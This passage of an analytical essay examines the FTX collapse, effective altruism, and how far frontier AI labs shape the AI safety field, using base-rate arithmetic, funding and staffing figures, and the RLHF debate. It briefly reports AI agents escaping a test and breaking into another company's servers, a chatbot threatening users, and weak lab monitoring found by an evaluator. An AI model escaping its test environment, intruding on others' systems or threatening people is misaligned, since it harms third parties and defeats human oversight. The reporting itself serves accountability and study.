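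Some effective altruists had noticed the danger. Participants in *How could we have avoided this?*, a forum discussion from just after the collapse, listed what they had known. Peter Wildeford, a researcher in the movement, had mentioned the risk to its reputation about six months earlier. An article from August 2021 had linked FTX's chief compliance officer to a cheating scandal at an online poker site. One participant had grown suspicious enough to set up a prediction market and investigate a little, but hadn't known what to do next.

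### Professionals who missed it

Investors with far more expertise, and their own money at stake, also missed the fraud. *VC giant Sequoia writes down $214 million investment in FTX to zero* (Mollman, 2022) quotes Sequoia assuring its backers that it had run a "rigorous" investigation before investing. Temasek, the Singaporean state investor, spent eight months investigating FTX, according to its *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022). It read FTX's audited accounts, hired outside lawyers and cybersecurity specialists, and interviewed employees. It also asked how separate FTX was from Alameda, and received assurances in a binding contract. It then invested $275 million and lost all of it.

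The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan lost $95 million after what it described as many months of work with experienced advisers. BNN Bloomberg's *Investor studied crypto for years, then missed FTX’s red flags* suggests that the fund overlooked an obvious conflict of interest, since Bankman-Fried owned both the exchange and a firm that traded on it. Temasek asked about this conflict but received a false assurance.

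Forecasters did no better. In Metaculus' *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, 39 people put the chance of a default by the end of 2022 at 2%. The question closed to new forecasts in March 2022, before that summer's crypto crash. In the equivalent question about a rival exchange, Metaculus' *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*, 72 forecasters put the chance at 3%, so they apparently thought FTX was slightly safer. FTX's collapse is some evidence that Jonas V had judged the danger better in 2021, because a default is five times as likely if the true chance was 10% rather than 2%, though one default doesn't refute a 2% forecast.

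Journalists put Bankman-Fried on magazine covers almost until FTX collapsed. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details from Alameda's leaked balance sheet, much of which consisted of tokens that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article appeared. Outsiders could recognise the problem quickly once they had the balance sheet, but hardly any of them had it earlier.

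All this makes it unreasonable to say that effective altruists should have detected the theft, but it does not excuse them completely. Temasek had put 0.09% of its portfolio into FTX, and Sequoia's main FTX holding was less than 3% of one fund, so both could absorb the loss. Effective altruists stood to lose proportionally much more, including their reputation. They had also heard from the people who left Alameda, and it is unclear whether any of the investors had.

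### What a warning is worth

Invented figures can illustrate how seriously a charity should take a private warning about a donor. Suppose 2% of major donors commit fraud, and 80% of the fraudsters are the subject of serious warnings. So are 20% of the other donors, because ambitious people make enemies and some accusers are mistaken.

Out of 1,000 donors, 20 are fraudsters. Warnings surface against 16 of them and against 196 of the other 980. Of the 212 donors with warnings against them, 16 are fraudsters, so when a charity hears a warning, the chance that the donor is a fraudster is 16 ÷ 212, or about 7.5%. This is nearly four times the 2% rate among all donors, but more than nine in ten of the people with warnings against them have not committed fraud.

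A 7.5% chance of fraud can still justify a thorough check on a donor. Suppose the check costs $50,000, a fraud would cost the charity $10 million, and the check would expose only one fraud in ten, since fraudsters lie to people who ask questions. For a donor with no warnings, whose chance of fraud is 2%, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.1 × $10 million = $20,000, which is less than it costs. After a warning, it is worth about $75,000, which is more than it costs, even though the donor is probably innocent. Refusing the donor's money altogether would be harder to justify, because a charity with that rule would turn away about 12 honest donors for every fraudster.

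TIME reports that at least three people warned MacAskill. These people had mostly seen the same events at the same small company, and many had left over the same quarrel. Three independent warnings about a donor, each with the same 80% and 20% rates, would raise the chance of fraud to about 57%. The warnings MacAskill received were stronger evidence than one person's, but probably much weaker than three independent ones.

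Good news should also have lowered the estimated risk of fraud. Suppose professional investors approve 90% of honest donors' companies and 60% of fraudulent ones. After a single warning, their approval would lower the chance of fraud from about 7.5% to about 5%. MacAskill was right to find Sequoia's investment reassuring, but it could not offset the warnings unless investors were very good at catching frauds.

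The movement already had a reason to check its donors. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Ben Delo, another crypto billionaire who had given money to the Centre, with failing to run proper checks against money laundering at his exchange. Semafor reports that the Centre then promised a policy for vetting all its donors and hired a firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Readers of MacAskill's post asked how thoroughly anyone had applied this policy to Bankman-Fried. One reader supposed that the larger organisations had checked him and decided on balance to take the money.

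Even a good check might have given the same false assurance Temasek received. Other precautions didn't depend on detecting fraud. One participant in the forum discussion suggested asking billionaires to hand their money to a separate body before anyone promised grants from it. Another said he would let an old mafia boss pay for malaria nets, but would not give him any status in return. Jonas V knew of people who had recommended leaving FTX's name off the Future Fund. These precautions would all have been sensible if the chance of fraud was 7.5%, and quite possibly if it was 2%.

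### Warnings about the AI companies

Early critics of the AI companies had an easier task, because most of the company actions that worried them were public. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many effective altruists read, objected to OpenAI within a week of its launch in December 2015. OpenAI then planned to share its research freely so that no single company would control AI. Alexander answered that if advanced AI is hard to control, sharing it with everyone lets the most careless developer set the pace.

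Alexander was right to expect that OpenAI would make it harder to go slowly, but wrong about an important part of how this would happen. As Deck recounts, OpenAI later stopped publishing many details of how it built its models and said this was for safety. It therefore contributed a good deal to the race while keeping its methods private and selling the results. Alexander's fear fits the scaling-laws paper better.

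In 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy's grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that OpenAI made humanity less safe. People who feared AI had persuaded rich donors that it was dangerous, he wrote, and the donors had then paid for another organisation to build it. Ngo made a similar complaint nine years later. But Hoffman was describing competition between research labs, which in 2017 had no products with hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT later made the race much bigger than his argument required.

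In *What just happened?*, Ngo can find very little public discussion from before ChatGPT of the community's silence about the AI companies. He names Alexander's objection, Hoffman's post, a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT there, and a post by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, which Ngo remembers downvoting. He recommends reading the comments under Hoffman's and Shimi's posts to see how strongly people resisted. Anyone who looked for objections could therefore have found them, but a newcomer who trusted the majority would have heard mostly reassurance.

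Karen Hao began reporting on OpenAI in 2019 and published her profile in early 2020. Deck credits it with anticipating the company's drift towards commerce and anticompetitive behaviour, when OpenAI still presented itself as an idealistic and transparent research organisation. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Hao's prediction was good, but part of it had already come true. By the time the profile appeared, OpenAI had created a company that could pay profits to investors and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. She deserves credit mainly for seeing these as signs of a lasting change while OpenAI still described them as ways to pay for its mission.

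"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper by Gebru and her co-authors, warned about the energy large language models consumed, about training data too vast for anyone to inspect, and about readers who would mistake fluent text for understanding. These warnings concerned harm from ordinary use, and they have mostly held up. The paper did not predict a race to build superhuman AI, which Gebru and her co-authors regarded as a distraction, so a historian would be wrong to cite it as an early warning of that race.

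By 2022, before ChatGPT came out, people in the AI safety community openly acknowledged that its supporters had helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders kept asking why they didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. The usual answer was that public shaming would mostly hurt the companies that responded to criticism, and give the lead to Facebook or China. Supporters also pointed out that the companies paid for safety teams and let them study the latest models. Some already expected Anthropic to become an ordinary AI company eventually.

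People in AI safety knew the main facts and had considered the objection, which weakens any defence of the field that relies on ignorance. Most of them decided that cooperation was the lesser risk. They may have been wrong, but a critic has to show that their reasons were poor at the time, not just point to the race.

The people who built the models may have foreseen the most. *What just happened?* mentions a long, unreleased document from about 2018 in which Amodei argued that AI would keep improving mainly by using more computing power. In 2019 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a talk there suggesting that AGI might be about six years away, and Ngo recalls that almost nobody at the company except Legg was sympathetic. Most safety researchers could honestly say that they had not expected such fast progress, but Amodei was betting on it.

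### The disasters that never came

A critic's correct prediction means little unless we also know what the critic got wrong. In *How could we have avoided this?*, one participant wrote that even a 1% chance of a scandal like FTX's had deserved someone's full attention. Another replied that this was hindsight bias, because effective altruists would have had to watch many similar dangers without knowing which one would happen. This participant asked for a list of those dangers.

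Suppose a movement faces 100 independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening, and a different critic warns about each. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, so some critic will probably seem prescient afterwards, and hardly anyone will remember the critics whose warnings didn't come true.

Failed warnings are easy to find. The people who left Alameda in 2018 expected it to collapse, but it survived for more than four years. Critics of the cryptocurrency Tether had been predicting its failure since about 2017, yet it survived the crash that ruined several others in the industry. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce lies, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Dylan Matthews's 2015 article against the movement's interest in AI is another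 example.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the warnings about effective altruism and the AI companies came true. Until somebody does, the best substitute is to ask how specific each warning was. In 2005, three years before Bernard Madoff confessed, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent American regulators a memo arguing that Madoff's investment business was probably the world's largest Ponzi scheme. He explained why the reported profits were nearly impossible, and regulators could have checked much of his reasoning. Nobody who complained to MacAskill had a case that specific or that easy to check.

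Hoffman's 2017 argument comes closer to a prediction than anything the critics said about Bankman-Fried. He described how fear of AI could lead people to fund another AI company, which critics could then watch for. Anthropic followed in 2021 and xAI in 2023.

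## How much of the field FTX and the labs account for

Hoffman was writing about AI companies, and the people who warned MacAskill were worried about one donor. Critics who end the history of AI safety with the companies or the donor usually mean to judge the whole field, so it matters how much of the field each accounts for. FTX's share is small, whether measured by money, people or published research. The labs' share is much larger and harder to estimate.

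### FTX's share of the grants

A dataset that one person compiled in 2026 covers 323 events and 129 actors in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026. The compiler traced $18.7 million in named grants from the FTX Future Fund to AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which draws on the fund's own grant database, estimates a higher total, about $32 million between February and August 2022. It leaves out later grants because recipients had to return many of them during the bankruptcy. By the dataset's figures, Open Philanthropy spent $81.7 million on technical AI safety in 2021 alone.

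The dataset's itemised grants come to about $764 million.

| Source of the grants | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 339 | 44% |
| Open Philanthropy | 177 | 23% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | 39 | 5% |
| FTX Future Fund | 19 | 2% |
| Others | 46 | 6% |

These figures are rough. The row for governments includes budgets they have announced but may not have spent. Open Philanthropy's row covers only the grants the compiler itemised, and the funding overview puts its total at about $336 million, including the 2017 grant to OpenAI. The row for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, looks too high, probably because it includes grants to other causes. The overview lists about $53 million from that fund for AI safety. FTX's share rises to about 9%, which is about as high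 as these sources allow, if we leave out the governments, keep the low figure for Open Philanthropy, use the overview's figure for Tallinn's fund and take the higher estimate for FTX.

In 2022 the fund mattered far more. Hao, in *Gods and Demons*, puts total spending on AI safety above $100 million that year, so FTX may have supplied almost a third of it. The fund made those grants in about six months, a pace of $64 million a year, which is more than the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. A critic in the summer of 2022 had good reason to think that Bankman-Fried was about to become the field's main donor. Hao also credits the fund with helping to raise spending in 2021, but it didn't open until February 2022.

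Hao reports that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and up to $1 billion, by the end of 2022. The dataset's compiler puts the launch pledge at about $160 million and treats the difference between that and the $18.7 million in named grants as money that never arrived. This comparison is misleading because the fund had also promised to support work on pandemics and other causes.

More than a third of the named money went to Redwood Research, which received $6.6 million in July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, and Redwood survived the loss of FTX. People who had small personal grants, or who had been promised money but not yet received it, were much more exposed to that loss.

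Most of the people now working in AI safety joined the field after FTX collapsed. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, so at least 700 of those working in 2025 must have joined after 2022. The dataset includes 24 organisations that started in 2024, more than in any other year. Among them are companies that study the inner workings of models and groups that test whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. Government funding also grew quickly from 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for the body that became its AI safety institute. Canada, Australia and the European Union followed with smaller sums.

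The record for 2024 partly reflects the compiler's use of live sources for recent years, which gave much more detail than the retrospectives mostly available for the early ones. Each new organisation also counts as one event, just as a summit of 28 governments would, though many have five people or fewer. The compiler found many of these organisations through the same forum writer's survey that produced the staffing figures, so the two sets of numbers aren't independent. But even if the true growth was half as large, a history that stops in November 2022 leaves out a great deal.

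### FTX's stake in Anthropic

FTX's largest payment to anyone in AI was the $500 million it invested in Anthropic. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised a total of more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic stake, by then 7.84% of the company, for about $1.3 billion in 2024. The buyers included Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026).

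FTX's place in the history depends on how we classify Anthropic. If Anthropic is an AI safety organisation, FTX put more money into AI safety in about a year than the $336 million Open Philanthropy had put in over multiple years. If it is a frontier lab, Bankman-Fried's main effect on AI was to help finance one of the companies competing to build advanced AI.

The second description seems better, because FTX expected a return and Anthropic needed the money largely for computing power to train bigger models. But under that description, the FTX story is less separate from the labs' story than it looks, since about 94% of FTX's AI money went to a lab.

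The FTX ending therefore describes AI safety in general poorly. FTX accounts for less than a tenth of the grants, and most people in the field today never had a chance to apply for an FTX grant. The ending is much better evidence about a few leaders, such as MacAskill and Beckstead, who heard warnings about Bankman-Fried and kept working with him. Their judgement would be open to criticism even if he had given a tenth as much.

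### Safety researchers inside the companies

Nobody knows what share of safety researchers the labs employ. In the forum writer's 2025 count, about 90 of the 620 people doing technical safety work (about 15%) were at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Readers thought the figures for the labs were too low, and the writer admitted estimating some of them from the companies' published research. A researcher at a Berkeley centre complained that the count left out nearly half of the centre's technical staff, and thought that university researchers in general were missing.

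A later count of the labs is four times as high. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, complained that the companies employed far too few people on safety. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Roughly 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Replacing the forum writer's figures for those labs with hers raises the companies' share of technical safety researchers to about 41%. The true share could be anywhere between these two figures, because the counts come from different years and nobody has applied one definition of safety work to all the organisations.

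Olson's figure can support two opposite complaints. Safety researchers make up 3.4% of the labs' staff, which makes safety look like a low priority for the companies. But those same researchers are two-fifths of the people in their field, which looks like evidence that the companies have taken it over. Both complaints could be true, because the labs are so much bigger than the field.

The labs may also outspend all the outside funders. The funding overview estimates a company's contribution by multiplying its number of safety researchers by their average salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs. An early calculation for four companies gave $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). With Olson's 373 people and an assumed salary of $300,000, the same method gives 373 × $300,000 × 2, or about $224 million. Outside funders gave about $111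 million in 2024, by the overview's figures.

Some insiders think even this understates the labs' importance. In early 2026 a safety researcher argued that Anthropic alone employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that hardly any of the community was independent of the company. One reader called this an exaggeration. Another thought it was wrong about policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work, since the most worrying behaviour often doesn't appear in the small models that outsiders can study.

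### Who publishes the research

The companies look less dominant in published research. A survey of three leading machine-learning conferences found 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and 2026. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together is at most about a tenth of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the survey's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had such a link, so most of the growth is coming from people outside the established community.

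This probably understates the labs' role. The surveyors sorted the papers with a language model, used a list of organisations they knew was incomplete, and left out blog posts and company reports, where the labs publish much of their safety work.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities and included material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. It found 383 papers on safety and reliability from the companies and 795 from the universities. But other researchers cited the companies' work far more, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had many more citations for this research than any of the universities.

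The companies also concentrate more on alignment and testing models before release, while research on bias now comes almost entirely from the universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers on medical uses of AI and nine from companies. They think companies avoid research that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. That is plausible, but the universities neglect these subjects too. Only 6% of their papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and harms of this kind, compared with 4% of the companies'.

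A company can also influence researchers it doesn't employ. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that safety's share of accepted papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by then exceeding that of AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva argues that the labs' safety policies, which mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, determine which tests people build and therefore which research gets money.

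If this is right, the labs could steer the field without hiring anyone. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about loss of control long before frontier labs existed, so the companies may have taken this list of dangers from the field. Silva, a critic of AI safety in general, also traces the narrow definition to the movement's intellectual roots.

### What the companies control

The number of researchers inside the labs isn't enough to show whether the companies have captured the field, because a safety team with real power over releases might restrain a company better than any outsider could. It matters more who prevails when safety work conflicts with the company's interests.

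Publication is one place where they conflict. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its dangers. Both spoke only about OpenAI, and drug companies and banks also review what their staff publish. But when a lab presents its research as evidence of its own safety, that evidence is less reliable if readers never see the bad results.

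The labs have also withdrawn some large promises. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had left. Anthropic had helped to invent policies under which a company agrees to stop if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The commitment was valuable to outsiders because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive, but the company could remove it without asking them. A company can reasonably say that pausing alone achieves little if its rivals carry on.

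OpenAI's change of legal structure is less clear-cut. The non-profit still exists, although people often say that OpenAI went from a non-profit to a company. Before October 2025, the non-profit controlled a business that capped its investors' returns. That month the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The cap disappeared, which gave investors more to gain from growth. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the directors and took about 26% of the shares, so it still has legal control. But it had legal control in November 2023 too and couldn't use it against the investors and staff, and the new structure didn't fix that weakness.

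In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) dates the first news report to 1 October. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

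The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. That July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

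Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what the three did with the information. If their account is true, these researchers were plainly not serving the company, but it could fire them. If OpenAI's is true, the dismissals may still make other employees careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three said they feared this effect on their colleagues. It would matter for every outside group that relies on the labs' staff to explain what the group is examining.

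### The outside checks

Some fairly modest checks on the labs are set by law, so a company can't drop them as Anthropic dropped its pledge. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Governments also employ safety researchers. In the 2025 staffing count, the British institute had 75 people, including those working on policy, which was more than any lab had. But Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names that year, and the British one now focuses more on security. Governments want to attract AI companies as well as regulate them, so their institutes are independent of the labs but still face commercial pressure.

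METR is perhaps the best test of the claim that the labs have captured outside groups too. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that it hired people from organisations close to effective altruism. METR also helped develop the kind of safety policy that Anthropic later weakened. If the claim is right, METR should be gentle with the labs.

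In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR would have had little reason to publish these criticisms if it had been captured.

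Those missing examples also show how much evaluators still depend on the companies. The same month, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, that let it remove confidential information and ask for delays. Some restrictions are sensible, since a report might reveal how to steal or misuse a model, but readers have to trust that the companies don't also use them to hide embarrassing findings.

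A history that ends with the labs therefore covers much more of AI safety than one that ends with FTX. The labs employ between a seventh and two-fifths of the technical researchers, produce the work that others cite most, and own the models that researchers want to study. "Capture" reasonably describes what has happened to several safeguards inside the labs, but it fits the university researchers, the state legislators and METR much less well. The evidence supports the claim that the labs largely decide what outsiders can examine, but not that they decide what outsiders conclude.

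## Whether things could have gone otherwise

The labs have so much influence over AI safety that a history of the field can reasonably end with them. But a critic who blames safety researchers for the labs, or effective altruists for FTX, also has to consider what would have happened without those people. If Google would have started the same race a year later, safety researchers only made it start a year earlier, and they deserve less blame than if there would otherwise have been no race.

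### What "inevitable" can mean

*Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), by the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. An outcome is necessary to the degree that it would still have happened if earlier conditions had been different, and contingent to the degree that small changes would have prevented it. This definition is more useful than calling an event necessary because it has causes, since that is equally true of a coin landing heads and of what happened at FTX.

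A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started. If you balance it on the ridge of a roof, a slight wind determines which side it rolls down. Physics explains both results, so calling the second one contingent doesn't mean that it had no cause. The marble also reaches the bottom of the bowl without anyone planning it, so a critic can say that a movement tended towards some outcome without claiming that anyone intended it. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a thesis chapter that cites Ben-Menahem, describes the same idea in terms of whether all or most of the paths open to us led to where we are now.

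Whether things could have gone otherwise depends on how we describe the outcome. A donor scandal or a company racing to build AI could have been inevitable even if the FTX fraud and OpenAI were not. A writer can make almost anything look inevitable by describing it loosely, or accidental by describing it precisely. In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016), Ben-Menahem accepts that claims about what would have happened depend on the description, but argues that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm them. Critics and defenders of AI safety often disagree because they have different descriptions in mind.

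### One path and many

Suppose an outcome needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of completing all five is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. If five independent paths like this could each lead to the same sort of outcome, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.83<sup>5</sup>, or 40%. There is then about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds, even though any particular path is unlikely to.

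Real paths are not independent. Several crypto billionaires might each have become a disgraced donor, but all of them needed a crypto boom. If the five paths share one step, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 52%, and if they share four, it falls to 24%. Paths can also replace each other. A researcher who doesn't join OpenAI may stay at Google and make Google's success more likely. In the extreme case, where at most one path can succeed, the five chances add up to 84%. The chance that at least one of the same five paths succeeds can therefore be anywhere from 17% to 84%, depending on how they are connected.

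The writer also partly chooses the number of steps. Ten steps that each have a 70% chance have a combined chance of less than 3%, and anyone can divide a story into ten steps. A long list of lucky breaks is therefore poor evidence that an outcome was contingent, unless the writer also asks what would have happened without each one.

### FTX

The fraud at FTX depended on a long series of events. Alameda had to find its first staff and money, mostly from effective altruists, and then survive the walkout of 2018. FTX had to make Bankman-Fried one of the movement's largest donors, which required a crypto boom and some trusting investors. Finally, he had to take his customers' money.

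Some of these steps could easily have gone the other way. If Bankman-Fried had let his executives buy him out in 2018, he might never have started FTX. The movement clearly made a difference at the beginning, because without it he would have had to find other staff and lenders. Its effect is harder to judge by 2021, when professional investors were competing to give him money.

Falling crypto prices helped expose Bankman-Fried's theft. If prices had kept rising through 2022, he might have repaid the money before anyone noticed, and many people would still admire him, even though he would have committed the same crime. A history that ends with the bankruptcy can make bad luck in the market look like part of the moral failure.

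These events were much more likely to happen in some form than exactly as they did. Some large crypto firm was very likely to collapse in 2022 after misleading its customers, and Celsius had done so before FTX. The movement was also very likely to be embarrassed by some donor, and it already had been by 2020, when prosecutors charged Ben Delo. Few people outside the movement remember Delo, because the movement depended on him much less than on FTX.

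Suppose again that 2% of major donors commit fraud. A movement with 30 independent donors has about a 45% chance that at least one is a fraudster, while a movement with two has about a 4% chance. Relying on a couple of billionaires therefore makes donor fraud less likely but far more damaging. The true rate for people who got rich quickly in crypto may be much higher than 2%, which would make FTX less surprising. It would also suggest that the fault lay more in taking crypto money than in the philosophy of the people who took it.

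### The 2017 grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a seat on its board, which gave the safety community a vote. The grant also gave OpenAI a respectable supporter. Holden Karnofsky held the seat until 2021, when Helen Toner took it over.

OpenAI could probably have replaced the grant, since Microsoft invested about 33 times as much in 2019. Without the grant, OpenAI might have turned to investors a little sooner.

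The endorsement was harder to replace. Some forum writers suspect that it mattered more to Altman than the cash, because it encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI and keep their doubts private. They think the movement might otherwise have persuaded many talented people that trying to build AGI was wrong. This is plausible for 2017, when OpenAI was small and needed recruits who believed in its mission. But the writers are inferring a strategy from its apparent results, and Altman did not become chief executive until 2019.

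*Stephen Fowler's Shortform* calls what happened "the default outcome", because private companies have rarely turned down huge profits and power. Fowler wants outsiders to re-examine the decisions of those closely involved, including Karnofsky and Christiano. Altman had used inevitability to excuse building AGI, but here it adds to the blame. If companies nearly always choose profit, a funder could have known this in 2017. Fowler's premise seems sound for companies in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's help to become a company that chooses profit.

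Altman's dismissal in November 2023 was highly contingent. If one of his allies had held Toner's seat, the board would have split three to three, and Sutskever would probably not have tried to dismiss him. The dismissal also depended on three board seats being empty. Altman's return was less contingent, because Microsoft, the investors and most of the staff all wanted it, and any one of them could have made the board's position very difficult.

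### Whether the labs needed the safety community

Safety advocates helped to start all three leading labs. According to *What just happened?*, for example, Shane Legg gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. But the later labs also depended on the earlier ones. Without DeepMind, OpenAI's founders would have lacked much of their reason to start it, and without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic. Anthropic relied most on the safety community, which supplied its founders, many of its staff and some of its largest early investors.

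A race to build language models may have been harder to avoid. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Google, Facebook and Nvidia all had strong AI teams that owed little to the fear of extinction. One of Ngo's readers argued that other organisations had begun scaling up AI as early as 2012, and that the safety community hastened progress by two to four years at most. Another thought that if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the industry for the past 15 years, people who never mentioned the danger would have built the same technology more slowly.

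*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* offers some evidence from a scale that combines many AI test results. In July 2024, Meta's best open model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI laboratory, had never accepted the safety community's arguments. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. A company evidently didn't need the safety community's arguments to build a leading model.

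But Meta and xAI were following others. By 2024 it was clear that large language models worked and that customers would pay for them, which removed most of the risk from spending billions on one. Meta's and xAI's success is good evidence that a race is hard to confine to a few careful companies once it starts, but much weaker evidence about who would have started it.

By early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, without RLHF (training based on people's preferences), but it did not release LaMDA to the public. The technology was therefore coming anyway, but OpenAI had a good deal of influence over when the public discovered it. A two-year delay would not have prevented the race, but it could have mattered a lot to anyone trying to prepare for it.

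### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The most careful attempt to measure the safety community's effect on the race came in the dispute over RLHF. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on the technique two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that supervised learning, in which a model imitates good examples, worked nearly as well, and that somebody would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed ("wildly," he wrote) that everything he did at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

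Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which most people ignored, and ChatGPT, which started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model between the two releases. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and most people hadn't realised how good language models already were.

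#### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared supervised learning with RLHF at OpenAI. For the supervised version, they hired 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked answers from the models, and the researchers used the rankings for RLHF. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and made them in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

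Ngo cites this experiment against Christiano, in which the contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo mistakenly adds that the larger model had received supervised training, perhaps because the paper's chart measures every model against a supervised one. The larger model was plain GPT-3 and had received neither kind of training, while the smaller one had received both, so we can't tell from the result whether supervised training alone would have been nearly as good.

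A more useful result in the paper is that the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised version about 73% of the time, when two equally good models would each win 50%. This counts against Christiano, though it doesn't show how much better the answers were, because a slight but consistent improvement could also win 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also partly answered the worry that InstructGPT had merely learned its own judges' tastes, by showing that people who had supplied none of the training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

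Later products give mixed evidence. In 2022 OpenAI offered a model trained by supervised learning on highly rated answers, and then a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One reader found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and the earlier one had also learned from human ratings.

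In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and sometimes threatened its users. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was "economically unviable". Others answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney kept repeating itself and other models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. One reader suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but prevents many terrible ones. That would explain most of the evidence, and it would mean that average scores understate how much RLHF matters to a company deciding whether to release a product.

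#### From dollars to weeks

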